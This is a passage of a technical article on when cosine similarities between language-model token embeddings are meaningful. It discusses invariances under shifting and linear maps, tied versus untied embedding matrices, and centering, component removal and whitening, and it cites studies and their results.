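Nielsen and Grivas also have a positive result, which concerns the order in which a model can rank its tokens. Token i ranks above token j exactly when

(u_i − u_j) · h > 0

Only differences between unembeddings matter here, so adding the same vector to every unembedding has no effect. Nielsen and Grivas prove that the cosines between all these differences determine which rankings the model can produce. The cosines between the unembeddings themselves are not enough to determine those rankings.

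Suppose three tokens have the embeddings u₁ = (2, 0), u₂ = (0, 2) and u₃ = (2, 2). All six rankings of their logits are possible, depending on the hidden state h. Halving u₃ to (1, 1) leaves all three cosines unchanged, but the third token's logit becomes the average of the other two. It can then never be the highest, and only two strict rankings remain. The cosine between the differences u₁ − u₃ and u₂ − u₃ does reflect the change, falling from 0 to −1. A value of −1 means that no hidden state can put the third token above both of the others.

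Language models are at risk, at least in theory, of having tokens that they can never rank first, because their output layers have far fewer dimensions than tokens. *Detecting and Preventing Unargmaxable Outputs in Bottlenecked Neural Networks* (Grivas, 2024) studies such tokens.

The result is hard to use for a whole vocabulary. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens have about 1.26 billion pairwise differences, and comparing all of these with each other requires about 8 × 10¹⁷ cosines. The result also covers only the rankings that some hidden state could produce. The model may never reach that hidden state, and a ranking doesn't determine how far apart the probabilities are.

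Ordinary cosines are more informative for a sigmoid classifier, which decides separately whether each label applies, depending on whether u_i · h is positive. Nielsen and Grivas show that the pairwise cosines then determine which combinations of labels are possible. Their poster gives word2vec, an older method for learning word vectors, as an example. Unlike a softmax, a sigmoid doesn't cancel a shared shift, so cosines that were meaningful for word2vec may not be meaningful for the unembeddings of a language model.

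### How close two unembeddings have to be

The softmax formula gives the log-odds of two tokens directly:

log(p_i / p_j) = (u_i − u_j) · h

A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

|log(p_i / p_j)| ≤ ‖h‖ · ‖u_i − u_j‖

If two unembeddings are close together and the hidden state isn't too long, the tokens must have similar probabilities. Distance is the relevant measure because, like the probabilities, it doesn't change when the same vector is added to every unembedding. The length of the hidden state matters as much, since dividing all unembeddings by 10 and multiplying all hidden states by 10 changes the distances between unembeddings without changing any probabilities.

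In a transformer, the final normalization limits the length of h. With all gains equal to 1 and no bias, the length is always √d, or 27.7 for d = 768. Suppose two unembeddings both have length 4 and their cosine is 0.9. The distance between them is 4 × √(2 × 0.1) = 1.79, so the bound on the log-odds is 27.7 × 1.79, or about 50. That allows one token to be e⁵⁰ times as probable as the other, which is no restriction in practice. The cosine would have to be at least 0.99998 to guarantee that the probabilities never differ by more than a factor of 2.

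The worst case requires h to point exactly along u_i − u_j, which is unlikely in high dimensions. If the normalized hidden states pointed in all directions equally often, the log-odds would have a standard deviation equal to the distance between the unembeddings. The two probabilities would then typically differ by a factor of about 6 at a cosine of 0.9, and about 125 at 0.27, the GPT-2 average. A higher cosine therefore means more similar probabilities on average, though it doesn't guarantee them for every hidden state.

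A pair of vectors with a low cosine can be closer together than a pair with a high cosine if its vectors are shorter. Two unembeddings of length 0.5 at a right angle have a cosine of 0 but are only 0.71 apart, so on average their tokens' probabilities differ less than those of the tokens for the two longer vectors with a cosine of 0.9.

### Shifting the input embeddings

Softmax doesn't act on input embeddings, so shifting them changes the model's computation unless something else cancels the shift. In GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the learned position vectors can cancel it. Adding a vector c to every token embedding and subtracting c from every position vector doesn't change the sums that enter the first layer, or anything the model computes from them.

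This works even though both models use the same matrix for embeddings and unembeddings. The shift also adds c to the unembeddings, but softmax cancels it there. In *Mech Interp Puzzle 1*, Nanda suggests that GPT-Neo's mean vector should be interchangeable with the average of its position vectors, and this argument shows that the exchange is exact, apart from rounding. Subtracting the mean vector from all of GPT-Neo's token embeddings and adding it to all its position vectors would lower the average cosine from above 0.9 to about 0 without changing the model's predictions.

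Many newer models have no position vectors and instead encode position by rotating queries and keys inside the attention layers (RoPE). The residual stream then starts as the token embedding alone, so a shift by c would reach every layer. A layer's bias could help compensate for the shift, as Nanda notes. But normalization divides the shifted vector by a number that depends on the token and its context, so the contribution of c varies and a constant bias can't cancel it exactly.

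LayerNorm creates one exception, because it removes any multiple of the all-ones vector. In an untied model whose layers all read the stream through LayerNorm, such as Pythia, one can add a different multiple of this vector to each input embedding without changing the output. Large multiples could push any cosine close to 1 or −1. Subtracting the average of each embedding's coordinates from that embedding removes the added multiples, but centering the matrix doesn't, because the multiples differ between tokens.

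What a cosine shows can also depend on where in the network it is measured. Yao and colleagues point out that in plain dot-product attention, one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and adjust the key matrix to compensate. This can change the angles between queries but does not affect the residual stream. The cosine between two tokens' query vectors is therefore much more arbitrary than the cosine between their input embeddings.

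### Stretching the space

The other major freedom, used in the table with tokens A to D, is to stretch the unembeddings and shrink the hidden states to match. Steck and colleagues illustrated how much this can matter in recommender systems. They simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters and learned vectors with 50 dimensions. Three choices of scaling factors, none of them extreme, gave very different cosines between the same items, although the predictions were identical.

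The final gain gives untied language models the same freedom. With a final RMSNorm, the hidden state is h = g ⊙ n, where n is the normalized vector before the gain, so a logit is

u_i · h = Σ_k u_ik g_k n_k

Multiplying coordinate k of every unembedding by 10 and dividing g_k by 10 doesn't change the model's outputs. Rotating the residual stream first and then rescaling the new coordinates can stretch the unembeddings along any set of perpendicular directions. Every invertible linear map is a rotation, followed by a stretch along the axes and another rotation, and the last rotation doesn't affect cosines. An untied model with RMSNorm can therefore be given any set of cosines that an invertible linear map of its unembeddings would produce, without changing its outputs.

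Invertible maps allow much more change than shifting does, since they can send any d linearly independent vectors to any other d linearly independent vectors. One could make the unembeddings of a token and its ten nearest neighbours all perpendicular to each other without changing the model's probabilities for any text.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states that a language model's softmax probabilities stay the same if one subtracts a constant vector from the unembeddings and multiplies them by any invertible matrix, provided that the hidden states undergo the corresponding inverse map. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) discusses the converse. If two models have the same number of dimensions and give the same probabilities, an invertible linear map must relate the differences between their unembeddings, provided that the hidden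 states and the differences between unembeddings each span the whole space. If the hidden states have no component along some direction, the unembeddings can have any component along it without changing the probabilities.

Some properties stay the same under every invertible linear map. For example, if the difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest", it remains so, because linear maps keep parallel vectors parallel. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, several properties of this type hold either in all equivalent models or in none. The set of possible rankings also stays the same, even though the cosines between embeddings, and between their differences, can change.

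Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested such maps on two small image classifiers. He multiplied the hidden states before the final layer by an invertible matrix and adjusted that layer's weights to compensate, so all predictions stayed the same. Cosines between hidden states changed by 0.13 on average in a network that recognizes handwritten digits, and by 0.05 in one that classifies small photographs. In the digits network, roughly eight of each image's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. Cain concludes that about 28% changed, but he bases this on an overlap of 0.72, which is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of different neighbours in both lists together. Neighbour lists were fairly robust to the maps he tried, but they may not be to stronger ones.

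He also treats any invertible map as harmless, because the next layer can undo it. But the preceding layers must also be able to produce the transformed vectors, and whether they can depends on the architecture. In a tied model, stretching the unembeddings would also stretch the input embeddings, and the normalizations in between would give different results. The next table shows which maps are possible in three common designs, leaving aside the special case of the all-ones vector.

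| Design | Examples | Shift unembeddings | Stretch unembeddings | Shift input embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied, learned position vectors | GPT-2, GPT-Neo | Yes | Generally no | Yes |
| Untied, no position vectors | Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek V3 | Yes | Yes | Generally no |
| Tied, no position vectors | Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 | Generally no | Generally no | Generally no |

For the models in the last row, the construction by Nielsen and Grivas still gives a model with the same probabilities, but the new model is no longer tied.

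### Does training on unit-length vectors help?

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* argues, in reply to Steck and colleagues, that training on unit-length vectors removes the freedom to rescale coordinates, because rescaling would change some of the vectors' lengths.

The published proof wrongly assumes that a vector can keep its length only if it has no component along any rescaled coordinate. A vector can also keep its length if one coordinate grows while another shrinks. For example, (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707) both have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.225 and the second by 0.707 gives (0.866, 0.5) and (0.866, −0.5). Both still have length 1, but their cosine is now 0.5. The proof's conclusion still holds for almost any real vocabulary. In GPT-2, keeping every token vector at its original length would place 50,257 conditions on only 768 scaling factors,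 and normally the only solution is to leave every factor at 1.

However, it doesn't extend to all invertible maps. A linear map's effect on lengths and cosines depends on a symmetric matrix, which has 295,296 independent entries in 768 dimensions. Keeping every unembedding at length 1 sets only 50,257 conditions, one per token, so many maps would meet them and still change the cosines between unembeddings.

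Ordinary language models don't meet the reply's condition, because they don't constrain the lengths of their unembeddings. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* itself concedes that normalizing such vectors after training, which is what computing a cosine does, can't remove distortions that arose during training.

A similar argument does work if we start from the hidden states. RMSNorm doesn't constrain the unembeddings, but it keeps the normalized hidden state n at length √d in every context. Suppose we fold the gain g into the unembeddings, replacing each u_i with g ⊙ u_i and treating n as the hidden state. Marconato and colleagues discuss a result that implies an invertible linear map between the hidden states of any two equivalent models of this type. That map must preserve the length of n in every context. There are far more possible contexts than entries in the map's matrix, so in general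 only rotations and reflections remain, and these don't change cosines.

If the hidden states are varied enough, folding the gain into the unembeddings and centering them makes the cosine between any two the same in all equivalent models with the same dimensions and a final RMSNorm. These steps take one multiplication and one subtraction per token. Cain's alternative, whitening, fixes the coordinates using the covariance of the vectors.

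The argument is weaker in practice because two models can behave almost identically with quite different cosines. This can happen when hidden states hardly vary along some direction, so the unembeddings' components in that direction hardly affect the probabilities. A final LayerNorm also requires subtracting the average of each folded vector's coordinates from that vector, because the normalized hidden state n has no component along the all-ones vector.

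### From cosines to probabilities

A cosine that is the same in all equivalent models can still fail to reflect how the model treats the tokens. What it would have to reflect is whether the two logits rise and fall together. Let w_i be the folded and centered unembedding of token i, and Σ the covariance matrix of n over many contexts. Leaving aside any final bias, w_i · n is the token's logit minus the average logit of all tokens in that context, and the correlation between two tokens' values is

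w_iᵀ Σ w_j / √(w_iᵀ Σ w_i · w_jᵀ Σ w_j)

If the hidden states vary equally in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity and the correlation equals the cosine. The more uneven the variation, the more the two can differ, as in the table with tokens A to D.

Activations in the last layers of real models are quite uneven across coordinates, as the outlier coordinates of Pythia-12B showed. A cosine between unembeddings gives such coordinates extra weight only if the gain or the unembeddings are large there.

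Computing the correlation directly from a sample of texts avoids the problem. For recommender systems, Steck and colleagues similarly recommend comparing items by the model's predictions instead of its learned vectors. The correlation is the same for all equivalent models because it uses only differences between logits, which the probabilities determine. But computing it requires running the model, and the result depends on the texts chosen, so this loses the main convenience of reading similarity from the weights. Even a correlation of 1 would not mean equal probabilities, since one token's logit could always be higher than the other's by the same amount.

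## Should input or output embeddings be compared?

In an untied model, the cosine between two tokens' input embeddings often differs substantially from the cosine between their unembeddings. Lopardo and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, a token's ten nearest neighbours among the input embeddings and its ten nearest among the unembeddings had fewer than four tokens in common on average.

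The input embedding determines how the model processes a token that is already in the text, and the output embedding determines when the model predicts that token. Two tokens can be alike in one of these respects and different in the other.

### Reading a token and predicting it

The simplest possible language model has no layers and predicts each token from the previous one alone. If the previous token is i, the logit of token j is

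u_j · e_i

where e_i is the input embedding of i and u_j is the unembedding of j. Such a model needs similar input embeddings for tokens that come before the same words, and similar unembeddings for tokens that come after the same words.

The English words "a" and "an" come after the same words, so their unembeddings should be similar. But "an" comes before vowels and "a" before consonants, so their input embeddings have to differ. "Am" and "are" both come before words like "happy" and "going", so their input embeddings should be similar, but "am" comes after "I" and "are" after "you" or "we", so their unembeddings have to differ. The contrast is less sharp in a real transformer, because a token's input embedding influences all later predictions, not just the next one.

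If the layerless model were tied, the logit of "Angeles" after "Los" would equal the logit of "Los" after "Angeles", because both are the same dot product. If all vectors also had the same length, the model would predict that every token repeats itself, because each vector would have its largest dot product with itself. The layers of a tied model therefore have to move the residual stream away from the token it started with.

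*By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2024) argues, with theory and experiments, that words with similar meanings tend to get similar input embeddings, while words that appear in similar contexts get similar output embeddings. Tying the embeddings, or using one matrix for both, assumes that words similar in one way are also similar in the other, which linguists call the distributional hypothesis. The paper recommends tying embeddings only for data that satisfy this hypothesis.

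The antonyms "increased" and "decreased" fit into nearly all the same sentences, so a model is likely to learn similar unembeddings for them. A high cosine between those unembeddings does not show that the words mean the same thing.

In *Leviathan*, Batley and Saha (2026) suggest that related tokens should be close together in the input matrix, whereas the output matrix has to separate all tokens. Their experiments give this idea only limited support. In a model with about 400 million parameters, replacing the input matrix with a function that builds each embedding from a few shared vectors lowered the loss from 2.784 with tied matrices to 2.724. But which tokens share vectors depends on the digits of their index numbers, so the improvement doesn't show that tokens with related meanings should be close together. Learning two separate matrices gave a loss of 2.801, slightly worse than tying.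 This disadvantage shrank from 0.178 to 0.017 during training and might have disappeared if training had continued beyond 8.4 billion tokens.

### Which models tie

Tying saves a larger share of parameters in small models. The input and output embedding matrices hold about 73% of all parameters in Pythia-70M, which is untied, but about 9% in Pythia-2.8B. Some developers therefore tie only their smaller models. The table combines data on several open model families from Lopardo and colleagues and from *Kronecker Embeddings*.

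| Family | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 8B and larger |
| Llama 3 | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Llama 3.1 8B and larger |
| Gemma 3 | All sizes | None |
| SmolLM2 | All sizes | None |
| OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 | None | All sizes |
| Pythia | None | All sizes |

Gemma 3 is unusual in that even its 27-billion-parameter version ties its input and output embeddings. For most models on Hugging Face, the `tie_word_embeddings` setting in the configuration file indicates whether the two are tied.

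### A token's own two vectors

In an untied model, one might compute the cosine between a token's input embedding and its unembedding to see how similar the token's two roles are. Guha did this for several untied models and found the two vectors largely perpendicular. He concludes that the model gradually transforms its representations from an input space into a distinct output space. Lopardo and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.012 in an untied version of OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

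A token's input embedding and unembedding can be related even when their cosine similarity is near zero. Suppose a model has two tokens with input embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) and unembeddings (0, 1) and (−1, 0), respectively. Each token's two vectors are perpendicular, but rotating the input embeddings by 90 degrees turns them into the unembeddings, so the two matrices arrange the tokens in the same way.

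Lopardo and colleagues found the single rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, that brings all the input embeddings as close as possible to the unembeddings of the same tokens. In OLMo-1B, this raised the average cosine between a token's input embedding and its unembedding from 0.012 to 0.440.

Some of that agreement is due to chance, because a rotation in 2,048 dimensions has about two million adjustable parameters. For V random vectors in d dimensions, the best rotation gives an average cosine of about

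0.85 √(d / V)

which is 0.17 for OLMo-1B with its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The measured 0.440 is far above this, so the two matrices do have a good deal of structure in common.

Word2vec is a more extreme case. Its skip-gram model learns a word vector for each word and a context vector for the word's role as a neighbour of other words. According to *Context Vectors are Reflections of Word Vectors in Half the Dimensions* (2019), the context vector is the word vector with the signs of half its coordinates flipped. For example, if a word's vector is (3, 4, 4, 3), its context vector is (3, 4, −4, −3), and their dot product is 9 + 16 − 16 − 9 = 0. Their cosine is therefore 0, even though one vector determines the other. In the paper, using this relation to train skip-gram halved the number of parameters and produced word vectors that were about as good.

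The cosine before rotation is still meaningful within a single model, because the input and output embeddings share the same residual stream. The dot product u_i · e_i is roughly what a token's embedding contributes directly to that token's own logit. A value near zero means that this direct contribution hardly affects whether the model predicts the same token again. The dot product covers only this direct path, so comparing the matrices after rotation is the better test of whether they organize the vocabulary similarly.

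### What a tied matrix resembles

A tied matrix has to do both jobs, and Lopardo and colleagues asked which job shapes it more. They compared tied models with similar untied ones:

- OLMo-1B exists in two versions with the same core architecture, a tied one from February 2024 and an untied one from July 2024.
- GPT-Neo-2.7B is tied, and Pythia-2.8B is an untied model with a related design and the same training data.
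- Qwen3-4B is tied and Qwen3-8B is untied.

Separately trained models don't share axes, so cosines between their raw vectors are close to zero whatever the models have learned. Lopardo and colleagues therefore aligned the matrices first, once with a rotation and once with an arbitrary linear map, which can also stretch directions. The table shows the average cosine between vectors for the same token.

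| Comparison | No alignment | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo: untied input and untied output | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 |
| OLMo: untied output and tied | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| OLMo: untied input and tied | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 |
| Pythia: input and output | −0.001 | 0.456 | 0.518 |
| Pythia output and GPT-Neo | 0.001 | 0.507 | 0.637 |
| Pythia input and GPT-Neo | 0.000 | 0.376 | 0.507 |

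In both pairs, the tied matrix is closer to the untied model's unembeddings than to its input embeddings. The difference is large for OLMo, at 0.719 against 0.525 with the linear map.

The mean vector may account for part of this difference. A rotation can line up the mean vectors of two matrices, which raises the cosine for every token. If both matrices have an average cosine of 0.3 between random tokens, lining up the means is enough to produce an average cosine of about 0.3 between the aligned vectors. Tied matrices and unembeddings often have a long mean vector, while untied input embeddings usually don't. Lopardo and colleagues don't mention subtracting the means.

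They also compared neighbour lists, which doesn't require aligning the matrices. The next table gives the average share of a token's ten nearest neighbours that two matrices have in common.

| Models | Untied input and output | Untied output and tied | Untied input and tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 46% | 73% | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B and 8B | 37% | 71% | 37% |
| GPT-Neo and Pythia | 61% | 41% | 37% |

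In the OLMo and Qwen3 models, a matrix's role affects its neighbour lists more than the training run it comes from. One OLMo model's tied matrix shares 73% of neighbours with the unembeddings of a separately trained, untied OLMo model, but the untied model's own embeddings and unembeddings share only 46%.

GPT-Neo and Pythia show the opposite pattern. Pythia's input and output matrices share more neighbours with each other than either shares with GPT-Neo's, so differences between the two models outweigh the effect of tying. One such difference is the tokenizer, so this comparison covers only the 36,938 tokens that the models share.

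None of the pairs fully isolates the effect of tying. The two OLMo versions used different editions of their training data, the Qwen3 models differ in size, and each design has only one training run. The result has the same direction in all three pairs, but its size could depend on these other differences.

### Why the output side dominates

Each prediction produces a gradient for every unembedding, but only for the input embeddings of tokens that occur in the text. To measure the imbalance, Lopardo and colleagues trained an OLMo-1B with tied embeddings from scratch and recorded the two gradients separately for 1,000 steps. The output gradient accounted for about 70% of the total, measured by gradient length.

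In untied models, the unembeddings also change faster. After 20,000 training steps, the average cosine between a vector and its random starting value was 0.56 for OLMo-1B's unembeddings and 0.87 for its input embeddings. The gap narrows later in training. By the end of Pythia-1B's training, the values were 0.21 for the unembeddings and 0.32 for the input embeddings.

This slow start lowers the cosines between input embeddings. If a vector still has a cosine of 0.87 with its starting value, the learned part accounts for only about 24% of its squared length. Two tokens with identical learned parts would then have a cosine of about 0.24, because their random parts are nearly perpendicular. In the unembeddings, where the cosine with the starting value is 0.56, the same two tokens would have a cosine of about 0.69. A low cosine in an input matrix can therefore mean that training has not yet overwritten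 the random start, which is most likely for rare tokens and early checkpoints. A cosine of 0.3 also doesn't indicate the same degree of similarity in both matrices.

To test whether the gradient imbalance makes tied embeddings resemble unembeddings, Lopardo and colleagues trained another tied OLMo-1B with the input-side gradients multiplied by 5. After 10,000 steps, they compared both tied models with the untied one at the same stage.

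| Tied model | Cosine with untied input | Cosine with untied output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.216 | 0.384 |
| Input gradients × 5 | 0.222 | 0.369 |

Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they are tiny. If the input side originally supplied 30% of the gradient, multiplying the input gradient by 5 should raise its share to about 68%, yet the matrix stayed much closer to the unembeddings. Changes this small, from one run per setting, are weak evidence that the imbalance is the main cause.

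The test may also have been unable to detect a larger effect. At that stage, the untied input embeddings still consisted mostly of their random starting values, which no other model could match. In a further comparison after 1,000 steps, the cosine with the untied input was 0.172 without scaling and 0.173 with the gradients multiplied by 10. Aligning two random matrices of this size with a rotation gives about the same cosine. A test at the end of training would be more informative, but it would require much more compute.

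The intervention didn't improve the model either. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 35.71 to 36.64 on Wikipedia text, and results on other benchmarks were mixed.

### Are tied embeddings more or less spread out?

Two papers seem to contradict each other on how tying affects the spread of embeddings. In Guha's measurements, nearly all the models with high average cosines are tied. But Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, found that tying lowers the average cosine. They trained small models in the style of OLMo, some tied and some untied, and obtained these averages:

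| Parameters outside the embeddings | Dimensions | Tied matrix | Untied unembeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 64 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 28 million | 384 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 75 million | 768 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Guha compared tied matrices with untied input embeddings, which receive no direct gradient from the softmax, while Kulkarni and colleagues compared them with untied unembeddings. Both results are consistent with untied input embeddings being the most spread out, followed by tied embeddings and then untied unembeddings. Guha also notes that the cosines in tied matrices are distributed like those of unembeddings, which fits what Lopardo and colleagues found.

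The Qwen3 models support the first half of this order. Guha's threshold, the average cosine plus two standard deviations, is 0.252 for the tied 0.6B model and 0.208 for the tied 4B model, but 0.060 for the untied 8B model. The number of dimensions can't explain the drop, because the untied Qwen3 30B-A3B has fewer dimensions than the 4B model (2,048 against 2,560) and a threshold of 0.065. But the untied thresholds are for input matrices, so they don't show that untying also spreads out the unembeddings.

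The second half of the order, between tied matrices and untied unembeddings, is less certain for large models. Kulkarni and colleagues' largest model is only as wide as GPT-2 Small, and the gap might close at larger sizes. For instance, Machina and Mercer found fairly evenly spread unembeddings in the large Pythia models.

Other training choices also matter. Across 108 models, Kulkarni and colleagues found that larger batches and stronger weight decay lowered the average cosine between unembeddings. Differences in these choices could explain some exceptions in Guha's data, such as the large tied Gemma models with low thresholds. Kulkarni and colleagues also found that models with more evenly spread unembeddings didn't reliably perform better, so a high average cosine doesn't indicate a bad model.

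### What the first layers do with the input

The first layers of a model combine tokens into larger units and add information from the context, so most of the model never receives the input embeddings in their original form. The cosine between two input embeddings is therefore evidence only about what enters the network.

Even the first attention layer doesn't compare embeddings by cosine. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* separates the layer's attention scores in GPT-2 into several terms, one of which depends only on the two tokens. Apart from scaling, this term is

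e_iᵀ W e_j

where W is a learned matrix that differs between the layer's 12 attention heads. It would rank tokens much as a cosine does if W were the identity matrix and all embeddings had the same length. In one head, which the paper calls head 1, the score is highest when the two tokens are identical, so it at least resembles a measure of similarity. In head 7, the fragment "iens" has its highest scores with " sap" and "Al", the beginnings of "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", the top five include " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

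The paper tested how well each head's scores distinguish token pairs that are often adjacent in web text from other pairs. Head 7 reached 0.88 and head 1 reached 0.40, where 0.5 is chance. Head 7 closely connects " sap" and "iens" because they form the word "sapiens", which doesn't require their embeddings to be similar. So a low cosine between two tokens doesn't mean that the model treats them as unrelated.

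The limits of the input matrix are especially clear for words split into fragments. The matrix has no row for "sapiens" to compare with the row for "human". The model has to assemble the word from " sap" and "iens", and the neighbours of either fragment indicate little about the word's meaning.

Lopardo and colleagues also examined the early layers, using hidden states instead of embeddings. For each layer, they trained a simple map to predict the model's final output from that layer's hidden state, and measured how far the result was from the model's actual prediction. At the input layer, the error was about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 bits in the untied one. The tied model also had the higher error in the other two pairs, and the gap narrowed in later layers. They interpret the gap as a drawback of feeding the first layers vectors that training has optimized for output, but acknowledge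 that later layers may compensate for it.

A comparison can account for early processing by running each token through the first layer on its own and comparing the outputs. People who study GPT-2 sometimes treat its first feed-forward layer as an extension of the embedding, because the model performs very badly without it. The first layer's outputs are closer to what later layers receive, but they still leave out the context, and computing them requires running part of the model.

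### Choosing by the question

Unembeddings are the right choice for questions about output, such as which words a model predicts as alternatives at the same point in a sentence. They also work for describing a direction inside the model by its closest tokens if the direction comes from a late layer, where it acts on the logits almost directly. Input embeddings are better for describing a direction that the first layer reads. Directions in the middle layers are harder to describe with either matrix because they are many layers away from both the input and the output.

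Input embeddings are also the natural choice for checking whether the model can distinguish two input tokens. A low cosine suggests that it can, but a high one may only reflect a shared mean vector. The dot product u_j · e_i shows whether token i directly makes token j more likely to come next. It takes one vector from each matrix, so a cosine within either matrix can't replace it.

A tied model has only one cosine for each pair of tokens, and the evidence from OLMo and Qwen3 suggests that it mainly reflects how similarly the model predicts them. If "increased" and "decreased" have a high cosine in Gemma 3, the most likely reason is that they fit the same contexts. To test separately whether the model also processes them similarly as input, one can swap the two words in a text and measure how much the later predictions change.

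## Do centering and whitening make the comparison more trustworthy?

The mean vector of any embedding matrix affects its raw cosines, which also depend most heavily on the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Researchers therefore often transform the whole matrix before comparing vectors. The usual transformations take seconds to compute and don't change the model.

Whether centering and whitening help depends on what the cosine should agree with. It could follow human ratings of how similar or related two words are, or it could follow the model's behaviour, so that tokens the model treats alike have high cosines. These standards can conflict. For example, "increased" and "decreased" are antonyms that fit the same contexts, so pushing them apart could improve agreement with people but worsen agreement with the model.

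### Four repairs

Let m again be the mean vector, r_i = e_i − m the centered embedding of token i, V the number of tokens, and d the number of dimensions. Let C be the covariance matrix of the embeddings, and p_1, p_2, … their principal axes in order of decreasing variance.

| Repair | New vector for token i | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Centering | r_i = e_i − m | V × d subtractions |
| Length-scaled centering | e_i − ‖e_i‖ m̂ | V × d multiplications and subtractions |
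| Removing the top D components | r_i − Σ_{k≤D} (p_k · r_i) p_k | V × d² multiplications |
| Whitening | C^(−1/2) r_i | V × d² multiplications |

V × d² is about 30 billion operations for GPT-2 Small and 2 trillion for Llama 3.1 8B, which a graphics processor can do in seconds.

Length-scaled centering replaces each embedding e_i with e_i − ‖e_i‖ m̂, where m̂ is the average of all embeddings after each is divided by its length. It subtracts more from longer vectors, which in GPT-2 tend to belong to rare tokens. The result equals ‖e_i‖ (e_i/‖e_i‖ − m̂), and cosine ignores the factor ‖e_i‖, so this method gives the same cosines as scaling every vector to length 1 and then centering.

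Mu and Viswanath proposed component removal in *All-but-the-Top* (2017). They studied older word vectors such as word2vec and GloVe, and found that even after centering, much of a typical vector's length lay in about 8 of 300 dimensions. They acknowledge that discarding the strongest directions is counterintuitive, because denoising normally discards the weakest. Their rule of thumb is to remove about d/100 components, which would be 8 for GPT-2 Small and 41 for Llama 3.1 8B, although they based the rule mainly on vectors with 300 dimensions.

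The original formula takes the dot product of p_k with the uncentered e_i instead of the centered r_i. This adds the same vector, −Σ(p_k · m) p_k, to every embedding, which brings back a shared component. The version in the table avoids this by using r_i.

Whitening keeps all directions but rescales them so that each has a variance of 1. Unlike standardization, it also removes correlations between coordinates. *IsoVec* (2022) points out that infinitely many matrices W whiten the same data, namely all those with WᵀW = C⁻¹, and that C^(−1/2) is a common choice. The choice doesn't affect the cosines, because whitened versions of the same data differ only by a rotation or reflection, as *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) notes. In every version, the cosine is

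r_iᵀ C⁻¹ r_j / √(r_iᵀ C⁻¹ r_i · r_jᵀ C⁻¹ r_j)

The four vectors (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) have a mean of zero and equal lengths, so neither kind of centering changes them. The first coordinate has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1, so whitening divides the first coordinate by 3, which gives (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Removing the top component instead sets the first coordinate to zero.

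| Pair | Raw or centered | Top component removed | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (3, −1) | 0.8 | −1 | 0 |
| (3, 1) and (−3, 1) | −0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| (3, 1) and (−3, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The repairs disagree completely about the first two pairs. Nothing in the four vectors themselves tells us which column is right.

### Tests against human ratings

In 2021, Biś and colleagues tried the first three repairs on the embedding matrices of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used four collections of rated word pairs, dropped any pair containing a word that the tokenizer splits, and correlated the ratings with the pairs' cosine similarities. The table gives the average correlation over the four collections, multiplied by 100.

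| Model | Raw | Centered | Length-scaled centering | Components removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, cased | 62.29 | 60.44 | 62.32 | 65.57 |
| BERT-large, cased | 61.90 | 58.66 | 61.18 | 65.72 |
| RoBERTa-base | 66.81 | 66.85 | 67.02 | 66.87 |
| RoBERTa-large | 61.29 | 64.09 | 65.49 | 64.38 |
| GPT-2 Small | 64.71 | 64.95 | 66.57 | 67.85 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 65.53 | 66.83 | 67.95 | 68.05 |

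Centering raised GPT-2 Small's isotropy score from 0.12 to 0.91, but the model's correlation with human ratings rose by only a quarter of a point. Centering made both cased BERT models worse. Removing components helped every model, but the gain was negligible in RoBERTa-base. In RoBERTa-large, it was smaller than the gain from length-scaled centering.

The effect of length-scaled centering also differed between kinds of rating, which the averages do not show. In SimLex-999, one of the four collections, the ratings measure similarity in a strict sense, so "coffee" and "cup" should score low although they are related. On this collection, centering lowered the correlation in five of the six models. On the relatedness part of WordSim353, another of the collections, it raised the correlation in five of the six, by 5.6 points in GPT-2 Medium. If this pattern is general, centering makes the cosine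 a better measure of association but has little benefit for measuring similarity of meaning.

Centering improved dot products far more than cosine. In RoBERTa-large, it raised the correlation between dot products and the ratings from 44.79 to 63.78. Raw dot products include the terms m · r_i and m · r_j, which vary from token to token and have nothing to do with how the two tokens relate. Cosine already reduces this distortion by dividing by the vectors' lengths, because vectors with a larger component along the mean also tend to be longer. Centering is therefore more useful for ranking neighbours by dot product than by cosine.

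Mu and Viswanath had reported similar gains for older word vectors. Their method improved the correlation on seven collections of rated word pairs by 1.7 points on average, and accuracy on analogy questions by 0.4 points. In their table, however, GloVe's correlation on the oldest collection fell from 76.96 to 74.36, although they describe the gains on word similarity as consistent across all seven collections.

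### Why the spread improves and the ranking barely moves

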